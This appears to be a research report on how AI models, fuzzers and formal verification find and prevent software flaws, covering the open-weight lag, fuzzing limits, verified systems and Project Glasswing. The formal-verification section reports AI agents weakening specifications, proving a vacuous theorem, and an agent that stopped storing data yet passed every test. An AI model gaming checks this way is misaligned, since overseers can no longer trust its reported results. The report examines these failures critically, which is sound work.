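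| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Several cyber tests combined | 6–7 months |

AISI measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so open-weight models seem to have caught up somewhat by the middle of 2026. The last figure in the table, which Epoch AI published in October, is higher, but that doesn't necessarily mean the gap widened again, because Epoch AI used different tests.

It is also unclear whether open-weight models are further behind in cyber work than in general. In May, Epoch AI put the general lag at four months, shorter than its cyber figure. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 lagged less in cyber work than in overall ability, which resembled that of a model released six months earlier.

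#### Why a short lag can hide a large gap

The lag measures how long an open-weight model took to match an older closed model, so it doesn't show how far ahead the newest closed model is. GLM-5.2 came out ten weeks after Mythos Preview, which scored more than two and a half times as high on ExploitBench. The lag was still four months because GLM-5.2 matched a model from before that jump in scores. If open-weight models took until December to match Mythos Preview, the lag measured then would be eight months. AISI warns that its figures don't predict how soon open-weight models will repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

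In June, the security newsletter Risky Business argued in *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that freely available models had made the dispute over restricting Mythos pointless. CAISI's scores suggest that this claim was premature for building exploits but closer to the truth for ordinary hacking exercises.

Extra spending can make up for some of the lag. In the study of task lengths, GPT-5.3 Codex retried the tasks it had failed, this time with a larger token budget. The length of task it could handle rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, a gain equal to about ten months of progress at the recent rate. A defender who spends heavily on running an older model may therefore match a newer model run on a small budget. But attackers can spend more too, and the result may not hold for open-weight models.

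### What the gap means for defenders

How far models trail the frontier differs between cyber tasks, so a single figure for the lag is misleading. Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that a model can be an adequate substitute for a frontier model at finding flaws, but not at breaking into a network on its own or installing patches. So far, models behind the frontier look like better substitutes for finding flaws than for exploiting them. Opus 4.6 found the Firefox flaws that it couldn't exploit, and TechSpot reports that GLM-5.3 helped uncover more than 1,000 critical flaws in open-source projects, including the Linux kernel.

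That pattern favours defenders who use cheaper models because, as Fort argues, defenders seldom need a complete exploit. If both sides had only models like Opus 4.6, defenders could still do much of their job, but attackers would need a skilled human to finish the attack. This advantage is shrinking as open-weight models improve. By October, Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build working exploits from published Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users.

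Exploits are also useful to defenders. A working exploit proves that a reported flaw is real, shows how much harm it can do and gives developers a way to test the patch. For memory-safety flaws, defenders can often prove that the bug is real without building an exploit. An automatic checking tool detects when a program misuses memory, so an input that triggers the tool proves that the bug exists. Carlini and colleagues say this is why all 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 reported in Firefox were real, even though the model could hardly exploit anything.

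But a crash doesn't show how serious a bug is. Mozilla accepted only 22 of those 112 reports as vulnerabilities. Maintainers with thousands of reports want to know which flaws attackers can use, and a frontier model is more useful for finding that out than an older one.

Using a weaker model to decide which flaws are harmless is risky. A company that relied on Opus 4.6 might have concluded from several hundred mostly failed attempts that the Firefox flaws were nearly impossible to exploit, and put off fixing them. Results from Mythos Preview would have disproved that within weeks. Mozilla avoided the problem without a better model because it had fixed all of those flaws in the next version of Firefox.

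## What fuzzing finds and where it stops

Fuzzers found memory-safety flaws on a large scale for years before language models could, and they still run continuously on much of the world's open-source software. If fuzzers caught nearly all such flaws, the gap between cheap models and frontier models would matter much less.

### How a fuzzer searches

The most common kind of fuzzing, coverage-guided fuzzing, keeps track of which parts of the program each generated input reaches. For a library that reads image files, it works like this:

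1. Someone writes a harness that passes the fuzzer's data to the library.
2. The fuzzer takes a sample image and changes it at random, for instance by flipping bits, deleting bytes or splicing in part of another image.
3. It runs the library on the result. Markers that the compiler has added to the code record which branches ran.
4. If the input reached a branch that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer keeps it as a starting point for further changes. It throws most other inputs away.
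5. It repeats this, often more than a thousand times a second, and saves any input that makes the program fail.

The fourth step makes this much better than blind guessing, because an input that passes the first check in the code becomes the starting point for passing the second.

Many memory errors don't make a program crash. The Heartbleed bug, for example, leaked a server's memory while the server kept running normally. So fuzzers usually run a version of the program built with a memory checker such as AddressSanitizer, which stops the program as soon as it reads or writes memory it shouldn't.

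A crash of this kind is reliable evidence that takes little effort to check, and no expert has to decide whether the report is plausible. Developers can rerun the saved input, see which line failed, and run it again after fixing the code.

A crash may still come from a mistake in the harness, which can call the library in a way no real program would. *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which up to 94% of crashes were false alarms of this sort. Even when the bug is real, it is hard to tell whether it matters for security, as *Empirical Notes on the Interaction Between Continuous Kernel Fuzzing and Development* (2019) points out.

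### OSS-Fuzz and syzbot

Google started OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously fuzzes open-source software, in December 2016. Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017) report in *OSS-Fuzz* that after five months the service covered 47 projects, ran 10 trillion inputs a day and had found more than 1,000 bugs, 264 of them potential vulnerabilities. By May 2025 it had helped developers find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects, according to the OSS-Fuzz project page, an average of about 130 vulnerabilities a month.

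Another Google system, syzbot, does the same job for the Linux kernel. It has reported more than 13,500 bugs since 2017, according to *Syzbot BoF (2025)* by Nogikh, Potapenko and colleagues. It recently began fuzzing proposed kernel changes before maintainers accept them. This gives defenders an advantage over attackers, who can fuzz the same code but can't keep a bad change out of the kernel.

No other kind of tool without a language model has a public record of finding flaws on this scale. But the record only counts bugs found, so it can't show how much harm the two programmes prevented or how many flaws they missed.

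### Why each new flaw costs more than the last

A fuzzer finds the easy flaws first. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how quickly the rest become harder to find, using nearly 300 open-source programs and more than four years of processor time. They found that finding new flaws at a steady rate requires exponentially more machines, while finding the same flaws in half the time requires only twice as many.

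They explain this by modeling a simple fuzzer as someone drawing balls from an urn and putting each one back. If a share p of all inputs triggers a flaw, the chance of finding it with n inputs is 1 − (1 − p)^n, the same formula as for repeated passes by a language model.

Suppose a program has five flaws, each ten times harder to trigger than the one before, and a machine tries 100 million inputs a day.

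| Inputs that trigger the flaw | Average wait with one machine | Average wait with 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 2.4 hours | 9 seconds |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 day | 1.4 minutes |
| 1 in 1 billion | 10 days | 14 minutes |
| 1 in 10 billion | 100 days | 2.4 hours |
| 1 in 100 billion | 2.7 years | 1 day |

In one day, a single machine will almost certainly find the first flaw and has a 63% chance of finding the second. A thousand machines will almost certainly find the first four and have a 63% chance of finding the fifth, so multiplying the spending by a thousand yields three more flaws.

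Real fuzzers learn as they go, and real flaws aren't so neatly spaced, but the measurements followed the same pattern. When Böhme and Falk plotted extra flaws found against the number of doublings in machines, a straight line explained more than 97% of the variation. By contrast, 512 machines would have reproduced in under a minute the crashes that one machine found in nearly six hours. Böhme and Falk simulated the extra machines by treating a longer run as a faster one, instead of running them all. They also ignored the overhead of coordinating machines, so finding new flaws probably takes more machines than their results suggest.

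This pattern helps defenders who fuzz first. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google is running a fuzzer on 25,000 machines and has stopped finding bugs. It then rents 100 times as many machines for a month and finds five more bugs. Once Google has fixed those, an attacker with the same fuzzer would need about 250 million machines to find another five in a month. Very few attackers could afford that many machines, but an attacker who searches by a different method doesn't need them.

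*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* models the discovery rate of the simplest fuzzers as falling to zero within a few months, while human bug hunters still find flaws a decade later. OSS-Fuzz has kept finding bugs partly because it adds new projects and harnesses, and partly because developers keep writing new bugs.

### Old flaws that fuzzers missed

The FFmpeg flaw that Anthropic announced in April 2026 shows what a coverage-guided fuzzer can overlook. FFmpeg divides each video frame into numbered slices, and one possible number doubles as a marker for "no slice here". Ordinary video has a handful of slices per frame, and the flaw appears only when a frame has more than 65,000. A real slice then gets the marker's number, and FFmpeg writes outside its memory.

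Fuzzers had run the faulty line five million times, but never with a frame like that. They had little to guide them towards one, because a fuzzer keeps inputs that reach new code, and a frame with 5,000 slices runs much the same code as a frame with 500. A reader who notices that two numbers can collide can build such a frame directly.

The mistake dates from 2003 and became a vulnerability in 2010, when developers reorganised the code. Every fuzzer and human reviewer since then had missed it, according to Carlini and colleagues, who don't consider it a critical flaw and think attackers would struggle to exploit it. Mythos Preview found it, along with several other important FFmpeg flaws, in several hundred runs that cost about $10,000.

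The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw would have crashed the machine, so a fuzzer that triggered it would have detected it, but triggering it was difficult. The flaw combines two mistakes in the code that tracks which network data has arrived. The first is normally harmless. The second seems impossible to reach because a number would have to be both below one limit and above another, which can happen only when the arithmetic wraps around. VentureBeat describes it as a logic flaw that required reasoning about how parts of the network protocol interact.

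A vendor picked these two examples for publicity, but broader evidence is consistent with them. OpenAI's agents found 948 exploitable flaws in the Linux kernel, which Syzbot had been fuzzing for about nine years. At least 545 of them were neither fixed nor under public discussion. Syzbot sends its reports to public mailing lists, so it had apparently missed those. The projects in Anthropic's crash test also came from OSS-Fuzz's collection, and fuzzers had searched them for years. Even the older Opus 4.6 caused around 250 crashes in them, though some of these may have been known bugs.

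An old flaw may also have survived because the fuzzing harness was faulty. Sheng and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 audit 586 harnesses that OSS-Fuzz was using for 70 projects. It identified faults in 53 of them, and maintainers have confirmed 45. The audit cost about $720. One harness for OpenSSL called the library's functions in the wrong order. After the researchers corrected it, the fuzzer exposed a memory-safety flaw that was more than 25 years old. The age of a flaw is therefore poor evidence that only a frontier model could have found it.

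### Flaws that fuzzers find and models miss

The best direct comparison comes from Google, which regularly runs both fuzzers and AI systems on Chrome's V8. In *Fuzzers vs. AI*, Groß (2026) reports that over six months BigSleep, which is built on a language model, found 45 vulnerabilities and the fuzzer Fuzzilli found 37. Only 25% of the reported flaws were found by both.

That figure probably understates the overlap, because once one tool reports a flaw and developers fix it, the other can no longer find it. In separate experiments on flaws reported since 2023, Groß estimated the overlap at about 60%. Even then, many flaws could be found by only one of the two tools, and Groß recommends that software makers use both.

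But fuzzing has lost ground quickly. In November 2024, just after BigSleep found its first vulnerability, its creators still expected fuzzing to be at least as effective overall, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google OSS-Fuzz Harnesses AI to Expose 26 Hidden Security Vulnerabilities*.

Models also struggle with some flaws that are already known. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (Sheng, Kezic and colleagues, 2026) tested three Claude models on 77 versions of open-source programs, each with at least one reported bug. The models could read the code and write inputs, but couldn't run a fuzzer on the program. Claude Opus 4.8 made 60 of the 77 crash. All three models failed on 13, including three versions of the XML library libxml2 whose bugs appear in OSS-Fuzz's records. The test didn't include Mythos Preview or other companies' models.

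Fuzzing is also very cheap to repeat. *Contextualizing Sink Knowledge for Java Vulnerability Discovery* (Fleischer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a Java experiment in which a 12-hour run on three processors cost $1.85 per harness. A project can afford that for every new version of its code. In C programs with good harnesses, fuzzing each version may catch a large share of new mistakes. An ordinary fuzzer caught a large share of the flaws from DARPA's 2025 final, though it had a favourable starting point.

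### Models that write the test program

Much open-source code has never had a harness, partly because writing a good one takes an expert who knows the library. A language model can write the harness instead, once, for a few dollars. An ordinary fuzzer then tries billions of inputs, and the memory checker shows which failures are real.

Google had used this method to find 26 flaws by November 2024, including a memory-safety flaw in OpenSSL. The model was code-bison, which was well behind the frontier even then. SC World reports that the new harnesses also tested 370,000 lines of code, across 272 projects, which fuzzers hadn't reached before. Google said nobody could have found the 26 flaws without the new harnesses.

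Early systems wrote many harnesses that didn't work. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025) studied three of them on 29 OSS-Fuzz projects. One common problem was that the systems couldn't distinguish a mistake in the harness from one in the project's build settings, so the model kept repairing the wrong thing.

QuartetFuzz, built by Sheng, Chen and colleagues, analyzes how other code uses a library before writing a harness for it, then tries to break that harness. On 100 test cases, it produced 96 working harnesses at an average cost of $1.65. These harnesses tested as much of the code as ones written by people. Google's earlier system produced 64 with the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

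QuartetFuzz also led to 42 reports of new bugs across 23 open-source projects. Maintainers had fixed or confirmed 29 and rejected two. The models cost about $800, or $20 for each of the 40 bugs that the researchers count as real. Pesoli and colleagues estimate that Mythos Preview's search of OpenBSD cost up to $417–$833 per finding, but OpenBSD was probably a harder target, so the costs aren't directly comparable. Two of the six researchers behind QuartetFuzz work at AISLE, which has an interest in showing that cheap systems work.

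#### Whether small models are enough

A cheaper model seems to write harnesses nearly as well. When Gemini 3.1 Flash replaced Sonnet 4.6 in QuartetFuzz, the number of working harnesses fell from 96 to 89, and they reached almost as much code. The scaffold mattered more than the model, since with a simple checklist in place of the full system, Claude Opus 4.6 produced only 76 working harnesses and Sonnet 4.6 produced 79. But these tests measured how much code the harnesses reached, which is only a rough guide to how many flaws they would find.

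Fleischer and colleagues counted flaws directly. Their system, Gondar, picks out dangerous operations in a Java program, such as running a system command. The model writes inputs that reach those operations, which is harder than writing the harness. Meanwhile, a fuzzer varies those inputs and passes useful ones back. The table shows how many of 54 known flaws each set-up triggered.

| Set-up | Flaws triggered | Total cost |
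|---|---|---|
| Fuzzer alone | 8 | $98 |
| Fuzzer alone, much larger budget | 8 | $3,264 |
| Gondar with GPT-5-nano | 27 | $182 |
| Gondar with GPT-OSS-120B (open-weight) | 29 | $148 |
| Gondar with GLM-5 (open-weight) | 35 | $392 |
| Gondar with GPT-5 | 37 | $2,429 |
| Gondar with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | $3,051 |

Spending 33 times as much on the fuzzer did not improve its results. The fuzzer reached 21 of the dangerous operations without triggering the flaw, usually because the input had to meet complicated conditions, such as being a valid archive with particular contents. Random changes almost never produce such an input, but even a small model can often write one from a description of the format.

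The strongest model found the most flaws, but GLM-5 achieved about four fifths of that model's improvement over the fuzzer alone, at an eighth of the price. The more expensive models in this test date from 2025, so the results can't show how many more flaws a late-2026 frontier model would have found. No version of Gondar found the remaining eleven flaws, mostly because triggering them required even more complicated inputs.

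Small models do worse without a fuzzer. On FuzzingBrain-Bench, which gives more points for harder targets, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 58, compared with 156 for Sonnet 4.6 and 196 for Opus 4.8. So a defender with only a cheap model should probably pair it with a fuzzer.

Better harnesses don't remove the burden on maintainers. When Sheng, Chen and colleagues asked 50 OSS-Fuzz projects about collaborating on AI-written harnesses, 24% were receptive, 10% refused and 58% never replied. Those who replied worried most about false reports, which they had received in large numbers from earlier automated tools.

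### Whether fuzzing alone could keep pace

If attackers also rely on fuzzers, a software maker that fuzzes its code thoroughly can probably stay ahead of them on memory-safety flaws at a modest cost, because the next flaw is so expensive to find. Fuzzing alone isn't enough against attackers who use language models, even for these flaws, which are the kind it finds best. The results from V8 and the Linux kernel show that models find many memory-safety flaws that fuzzers miss, and running fuzzers on more machines would close that gap very slowly.

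Fuzzers miss many flaws because they lack a harness or can't produce a complicated file format, and adding a cheap model can supply both. Nobody has shown that this also finds most flaws like the one in FFmpeg, where the fuzzer already had the harness and the file format but the trigger was an extremely unusual value. For C software that handles untrusted data, such as video players and network code, a defender without a frontier model would still have reason to worry about an attacker who has one.

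Fuzzing is much less effective at finding flaws that violate a security rule without crashing the program. Suppose a hospital's website lets any patient open another patient's records by changing a number in the web address. The program reads a valid record, displays it correctly and never crashes, so a fuzzer would not detect the flaw.

Developers can give fuzzers more to look for. The Java fuzzer in Gondar, for example, raises an alarm if an input would make the program run a command of the attacker's choice. *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) studies language models that write further checks for OSS-Fuzz harnesses. Such a check might test that compressing a file and then decompressing it returns the original. But someone has to state each rule, and the rule about who may open which record exists only in the hospital's policies and perhaps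 in its developers' heads.

For these flaws, the practical alternative to a fuzzer is a person or a model that reads the code. Cheap models did this well for JavaScript applications in AISLE's test, which gave them the right files. In Semgrep's test, where models had to search whole codebases, even Claude Opus 5 missed most of the flaws that let one user open another's records.

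## Formal verification and memory-safe languages

Fuzzers and AI models look for flaws one at a time, and a search that finds nothing may have been too weak. A formal proof rules out a whole class of flaws for every possible input. Computer scientists have worked on such proofs since the 1960s, but the proofs took so much expert labour that they wrote them for only a few small, critical systems. AI models can now do much of that labour.

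### What a proof consists of

Formal verification needs a specification, a program, a proof and a checker. The specification states exactly what the program must or must never do. The proof is a chain of small logical steps from the program's code to the specification. The checker is software that rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. Most checkers are part of larger programs for writing proofs, such as Rocq (formerly Coq), Lean and Isabelle.

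Heartbleed makes a small example. The flawed code answered messages in which the sender supplied some data and a number giving its length. A safe version works like this:

1. Receive a message with n bytes of data, which the sender claims is k bytes long.
2. If k is greater than n, send nothing.
3. Otherwise, send back the first k bytes of the data.

The specification is that the program never sends a byte that wasn't in the data. The proof has two cases. If k is greater than n, the program sends nothing. If k is at most n, the first k bytes all lie within the data. These cases cover every k, so the specification always holds. OpenSSL's programmers had in effect left out step 2. Without that step, the proof fails when k is greater than n, and the checker would reject it.

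The proof covers every value of k, including those a tester would not try. If the proof's assumptions are true, it holds however capable the attacker's model is. A software maker has to revisit its proof only when someone changes the code, not when attackers get a better model. An attacker with a frontier model would have to look for a weakness the proof doesn't cover, such as a hardware fault or a stolen password.

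Even a program that never replied to anyone would satisfy the specification in this example. In the proof, k can be a number of any size, but a real computer stores it in a fixed amount of space, where a large value can wrap around to a small one.

A proof checker tests whether a proof is valid, regardless of who wrote it. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes proofs an ideal job for language models, because the checker rejects invalid proofs and the model tries again. The checker is small, runs without a language model and counts as a narrow tool, even if a frontier model writes the proofs. However, it can still have bugs. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, reports that when a model produces a new proof, people now consider whether it might have exploited a bug in Lean's checker, and run a separate program to guard against this.

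### The record of verified systems

The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel (a small operating-system core that keeps other programs apart). According to Kleppmann, the 2009 version had 8,700 lines of C. Proving it correct took 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years, or about half a working day for each line of C.

*The Proof*, by Trustworthy Systems, the research group that did this work, states that the seL4 kernel's binary code does what its specification describes "and nothing more", which rules out memory-safety flaws. The kernel also stops programs from reading or changing data without permission. According to seL4's own site, the proofs extend to the binary code, so nobody has to trust the compiler that produced it. The original proof assumed that the hardware, the start-up code and some hand-written assembly code worked correctly.

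DARPA tested seL4 against human attackers in a programme called HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems). In 2015 the programme's engineers installed seL4 and other carefully built software on the Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly without a pilot. DARPA then gave a team of professional hackers six weeks and control of one part of the onboard computer. That part ran ordinary, unverified software, but the hackers failed to reach the flight controls from it, so the verified kernel contained the intrusion. This was only one exercise, and today's AI models might find routes that those hackers missed.

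Random testing of compilers provides a fairer comparison, because the same test covered verified and unverified software. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that its output behaves as the original program does. Researchers at the University of Utah fed randomly generated programs to a range of compilers and reported more than 325 bugs by 2011. They found errors in the optimisation stages of every other compiler, but no such errors in CompCert's verified stages after about six years of processor time. They found bugs in the unverified part of CompCert that reads the C code. They also found a fault in its code for PowerPC chips, which occurred because the formal description of the chip left out a limit on the size of certain numbers.

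Verified code has spread furthest in cryptography. Firefox has used code from HACL\*, a verified library, since 2017, and Chrome uses verified arithmetic from another project, Fiat Cryptography. Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* credits HACL\* with showing that verified cryptography can also be fast. Billions of people therefore run some verified code every day, though it makes up a tiny part of each browser. Microsoft is rewriting its main cryptographic library, SymCrypt, in Rust and verifying the result, according to slides from Lean (2026). Son Ho, who works on SymCrypt, says in the slides that "we are verifying code faster than we can write it."

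### How verified systems still fail

A correct security proof can leave out behavior that an attacker can exploit. In 2017 the researcher Mathy Vanhoef broke WPA2, the standard that encrypted most Wi-Fi traffic, by tricking devices into reinstalling a key they had already used. Other researchers had correctly proved that the exchange for setting up the key kept it secret, but their proofs did not specify when a device should install the key.

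The processor can also behave in ways that the proof doesn't model. The Spectre attacks, disclosed in 2018, let a program infer secret data from how long operations took. seL4's proofs don't cover timing, so they offered no assurance against these attacks.

Verified code also runs alongside code that hasn't been verified. Google DeepMind's recent proof about the messaging app Signal covers the library that encrypts one-to-one chats. According to *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*, the proof doesn't cover group chats, the phone apps, key generation or side-channel attacks, including those that exploit timing. An attacker who takes over someone's phone can read the messages without breaking the encryption.

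Trying to write a proof sometimes exposes a false assumption. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes a proof of xv6, a small operating-system kernel that MIT uses for teaching. The proof relied on an official mathematical description of RISC-V, an open processor design. One step failed because the description had a bug that let one processor core accidentally restore a memory permission another core had just removed. However, this only catches errors that obstruct the proof, so an error that makes the theorem easier to prove can go unnoticed.

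AI creates more opportunities for that second kind of error. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich kept specifications and proofs in the same file, their AI agents sometimes weakened a specification to make the proof easier. Later the agents proved that xv6's files would survive a power failure, but the theorem assumed that every restart began with a fresh disk, so it proved nothing useful. An agent had recorded this problem in a long project document, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich discovered it only when they asked whether the work was finished.

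Writing good specifications is hard for people too. An audit of CLEVER, a benchmark for AI-written verified code, found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of the benchmark's 161 entries, and CLEVER's creators have accepted the audit. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing what to prove and what to assume. Their employer sells help with those choices, but the xv6 project supports their argument. In *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards*, Lorica (2026) recalls an AI agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and the database passed every test because none of them checked that the data was stored.

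Keles therefore wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and to name the properties someone has proved. Ethereum Foundation researchers applied this sort of scrutiny to a company's announcement about a system called SP1. One assumption they listed was that statements proved about separate components still held when the components were joined.

### Memory-safe languages

A memory-safe language gives part of the benefit of a proof for much less work. Memory safety is the same property for every program, so programmers don't have to write a specification or a proof. C relies on the programmer to stay within the right memory. Rust's compiler rejects most code that could use memory after freeing it, and the compiled program checks that each access to a list stays inside the list. In Rust, Heartbleed's extra read would have produced an error or stopped the program instead of leaking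 passwords.

Like a proof, memory safety doesn't weaken as attackers' models improve. The main exception to its protection is Rust code marked "unsafe", where the programmer is responsible for some of the safety checks the compiler normally does. According to the Lean slides, unsafe code accounts for about two thirds of vulnerabilities in the Rust ecosystem. Like fuzzing, memory safety does little about flaws in a program's logic, such as the one in the hospital website.

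The best long-run evidence comes from Google's Android. Its memory-safety flaws fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025). *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that in 2025 they made up less than 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time. Google achieved this mainly by writing new code in memory-safe languages, since most memory-safety flaws were in recently written code. The switch didn't slow its programmers down. They withdrew Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes and spent 25% less time reviewing them.

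Vander Stoep also estimates that Android's Rust code has a thousandth as many memory-safety flaws per line as its C and C++ code. The Rust figure is imprecise because it comes from a single potential flaw, which Google fixed before release, in about five million lines. People have also had many more years to find flaws in the C and C++ code. Even a hundredfold difference would be a larger improvement than any flaw-finding tool has shown.

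All these figures predate the large AI searches of 2026. The old C code remains, and according to Android's undated documentation, more than 70% of the platform's code is in memory-unsafe languages. Google's approach depends on old code becoming safer as people find and fix its flaws. The 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD is a reason to doubt that age alone makes code safe from a better searcher.

#### Translating old code

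Someone has to rewrite old C code in Rust before it can benefit from Rust's memory safety. A tool called C2Rust does this mechanically, but it keeps C's way of handling memory and so produces mostly unsafe Rust. In 2024, DARPA started a programme called TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust) to automate translation into the kind of Rust a skilled programmer would write. In December 2025, Microsoft engineer Galen Hunt set a research goal of one engineer translating a million lines of code in a month.

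Rewriting a program in a memory-safe language can remove memory-safety flaws but introduce other bugs. In October 2025, the Linux distribution Ubuntu released a version with many basic commands rewritten in Rust. A bug in the new date command stopped some machines from checking for updates automatically. Developers therefore need extensive tests or a proof to show that the new program behaves like the old one.

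### Who writes the proofs now

Kleppmann guessed in late 2025 that perhaps a few hundred people in the world could write proofs like seL4's. AI systems were not yet a good substitute for them. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) lists earlier systems that proved between 12% and 48% of the theorems they attempted in Coq.

Kan and colleagues' system, Aria, gives a whole theorem to Claude Opus 4.7, running in an ordinary programming agent. A proof checker tests each attempt and returns the exact error if it fails, and the agent can try up to 30 times. Other software blocks shortcuts, such as marking a theorem as proved without a proof or deleting it. They tested Aria on Iris, a library for reasoning about programs that do several things at once. A single Iris proof can take an expert days.

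Two other projects tested much cheaper models. *Can Open-Weight LLMs Produce Kernel-Verified Coq Proofs?* (2026) gave six open-weight models one attempt at each of 100 theorems. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) used a 7-billion-parameter model, small enough to run locally, on theorems from seL4.

| Model | Theorems | Share proved |
|---|---|---|
| Six open-weight models, one attempt | 100 in Coq | 0–12% |
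| Local 7-billion-parameter model | 660 from seL4 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Aria | 4,257 from Iris | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Aria | 217 about Rust's standard libraries | 100% |

The rows differ in more than the model. The open-weight models got no error messages and no second attempt, and the theorems weren't equally hard. Iris's human-written proofs have also been public for years, so many of them were probably in Opus 4.7's training data. Aria also proved all 72 theorems in a somewhat better test, which used theorems that nobody had yet ported from Iris to Lean, though the Coq originals were public.

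Specialised knowledge seems to matter a lot with seL4. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, leading models in late 2025, on one seL4 theorem. Both recognised the project but failed to use its special proof commands correctly. This was only one theorem, but the local model's 52% suggests that training on the right material can largely make up for a model's smaller size.

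When Kan and colleagues published their Opus 4.7 results in July 2026, Anthropic had already released the stronger Opus 4.8 and also had the restricted Mythos Preview. Judging by those results, a model slightly behind the frontier can fill in proofs once people have written the definitions and stated the theorems.

Planning a large proof seems to require a stronger model than writing individual proofs does. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used Fable, Anthropic's strongest family of models, to direct the big changes to the xv6 proof and keep the specifications meaningful. They found the cheaper Opus and Sonnet models adequate for individual proofs that didn't involve designing the overall plan. People still did a lot of the design, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as the paper.

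Mixing models also saves money. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) describes a system that chooses which agent should attempt each theorem. The system had the best success rate on five benchmarks and cost up to 30.9% less than its strongest competitor. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) describes a leading agent that proves 94% of the theorems on a benchmark of verification projects, but it calls model fees prohibitively high, which is why such savings matter.

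So a defender who wants a large new proof today probably needs a frontier model or experts, who are very scarce. But the proof of a given program doesn't get harder when attackers get a better model, so a model that can write it now will still be able to write it in five years. The best open-weight models lag the frontier by so little that they may already match Opus 4.7 at routine proofs. A company also doesn't need any model to use a library that somebody else has verified.

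### How much software the proofs cover

The xv6 project shows how much less work verification now takes. The kernel has 6,657 lines of code, somewhat fewer than seL4 had in 2009, and its developers didn't design it to be verified. The proof took 102 days, including building the framework, and runs to 1.6 million lines. It exposed ten bugs in the kernel and one in a text-search program, some of which could crash the system. But it lacks an important part of seL4's result, a proof that one program can't leak data to another.

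Other groups have moved on to software that people actually use:

- Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Anthropic did the work with Theorem, a verification start-up.
- Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, proved the main security properties of Signal's library in the machine code for Arm processors, which most phones use. Their agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. (The company's announcement, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, gives the figure as over three million.) The proof rests on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that people have to trust. It found no new flaws.
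- Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a proof about a complete Linux program on x86 processors, which run most servers. It took frontier models and expert guidance.

Anthropic's project addresses the weakness of fuzzing most directly, because it turned fuzzing harnesses into specifications. For each harness, Claude proved that the program exits normally on every input, with no crash or memory-safety error. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover only 239 harnesses and inputs under 64 megabytes, on a simplified model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. Most people run these libraries on x86 or Arm processors, so for them the proofs are strong evidence about the shared source code but not a guarantee about the compiled program on their machines.

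The 123 libraries are roughly an eighth of the projects in OSS-Fuzz. Verified code is still a tiny share of all deployed software. Verifying the Linux kernel, which has about 40 million lines of code, would take around 92,000 person-years at seL4's rate, or about 1,700 years for one team at the xv6 project's rate. Many teams of agents could work in parallel and reuse much of the xv6 framework, but most of Linux is more complicated than xv6.

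Size probably matters less when AI writes the proofs than it did when people wrote them. Keles says Claude wrote a billion lines of Rocq for Anthropic's project, or about four million per harness. Keeping proofs up to date is also becoming practical. Whenever Kaashoek and Zeldovich changed and recompiled xv6, an agent repaired the proofs within several hours. Linux changes every day, though, and its maintainers would have to accept the proofs as part of their work.

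*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends starting with widely used programs of fewer than 200,000 lines, and only where there are concrete plans to adopt the verified version. It treats verifying programs of more than a million lines as a high-risk bet. The HACMS exercise suggests starting with small programs like kernels, since a verified kernel protected the helicopter even though most of the software around it was unverified.

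## What happened when large software makers got a frontier model first

Most software has not been proven free of flaws, so its makers still have to search for them. In 2026, some of the largest makers could use a frontier model for this months before their competitors could. Their results are the best available evidence of what access to such a model adds.

### Who got access and when

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with 11 other partners: four makers of widely used software and cloud services (Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services), the chip and network companies NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations, which Anthropic didn't name, also received Claude Mythos Preview to search their own code and open-source software. Anthropic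 promised up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Many partners had been using the model for several weeks before the launch.

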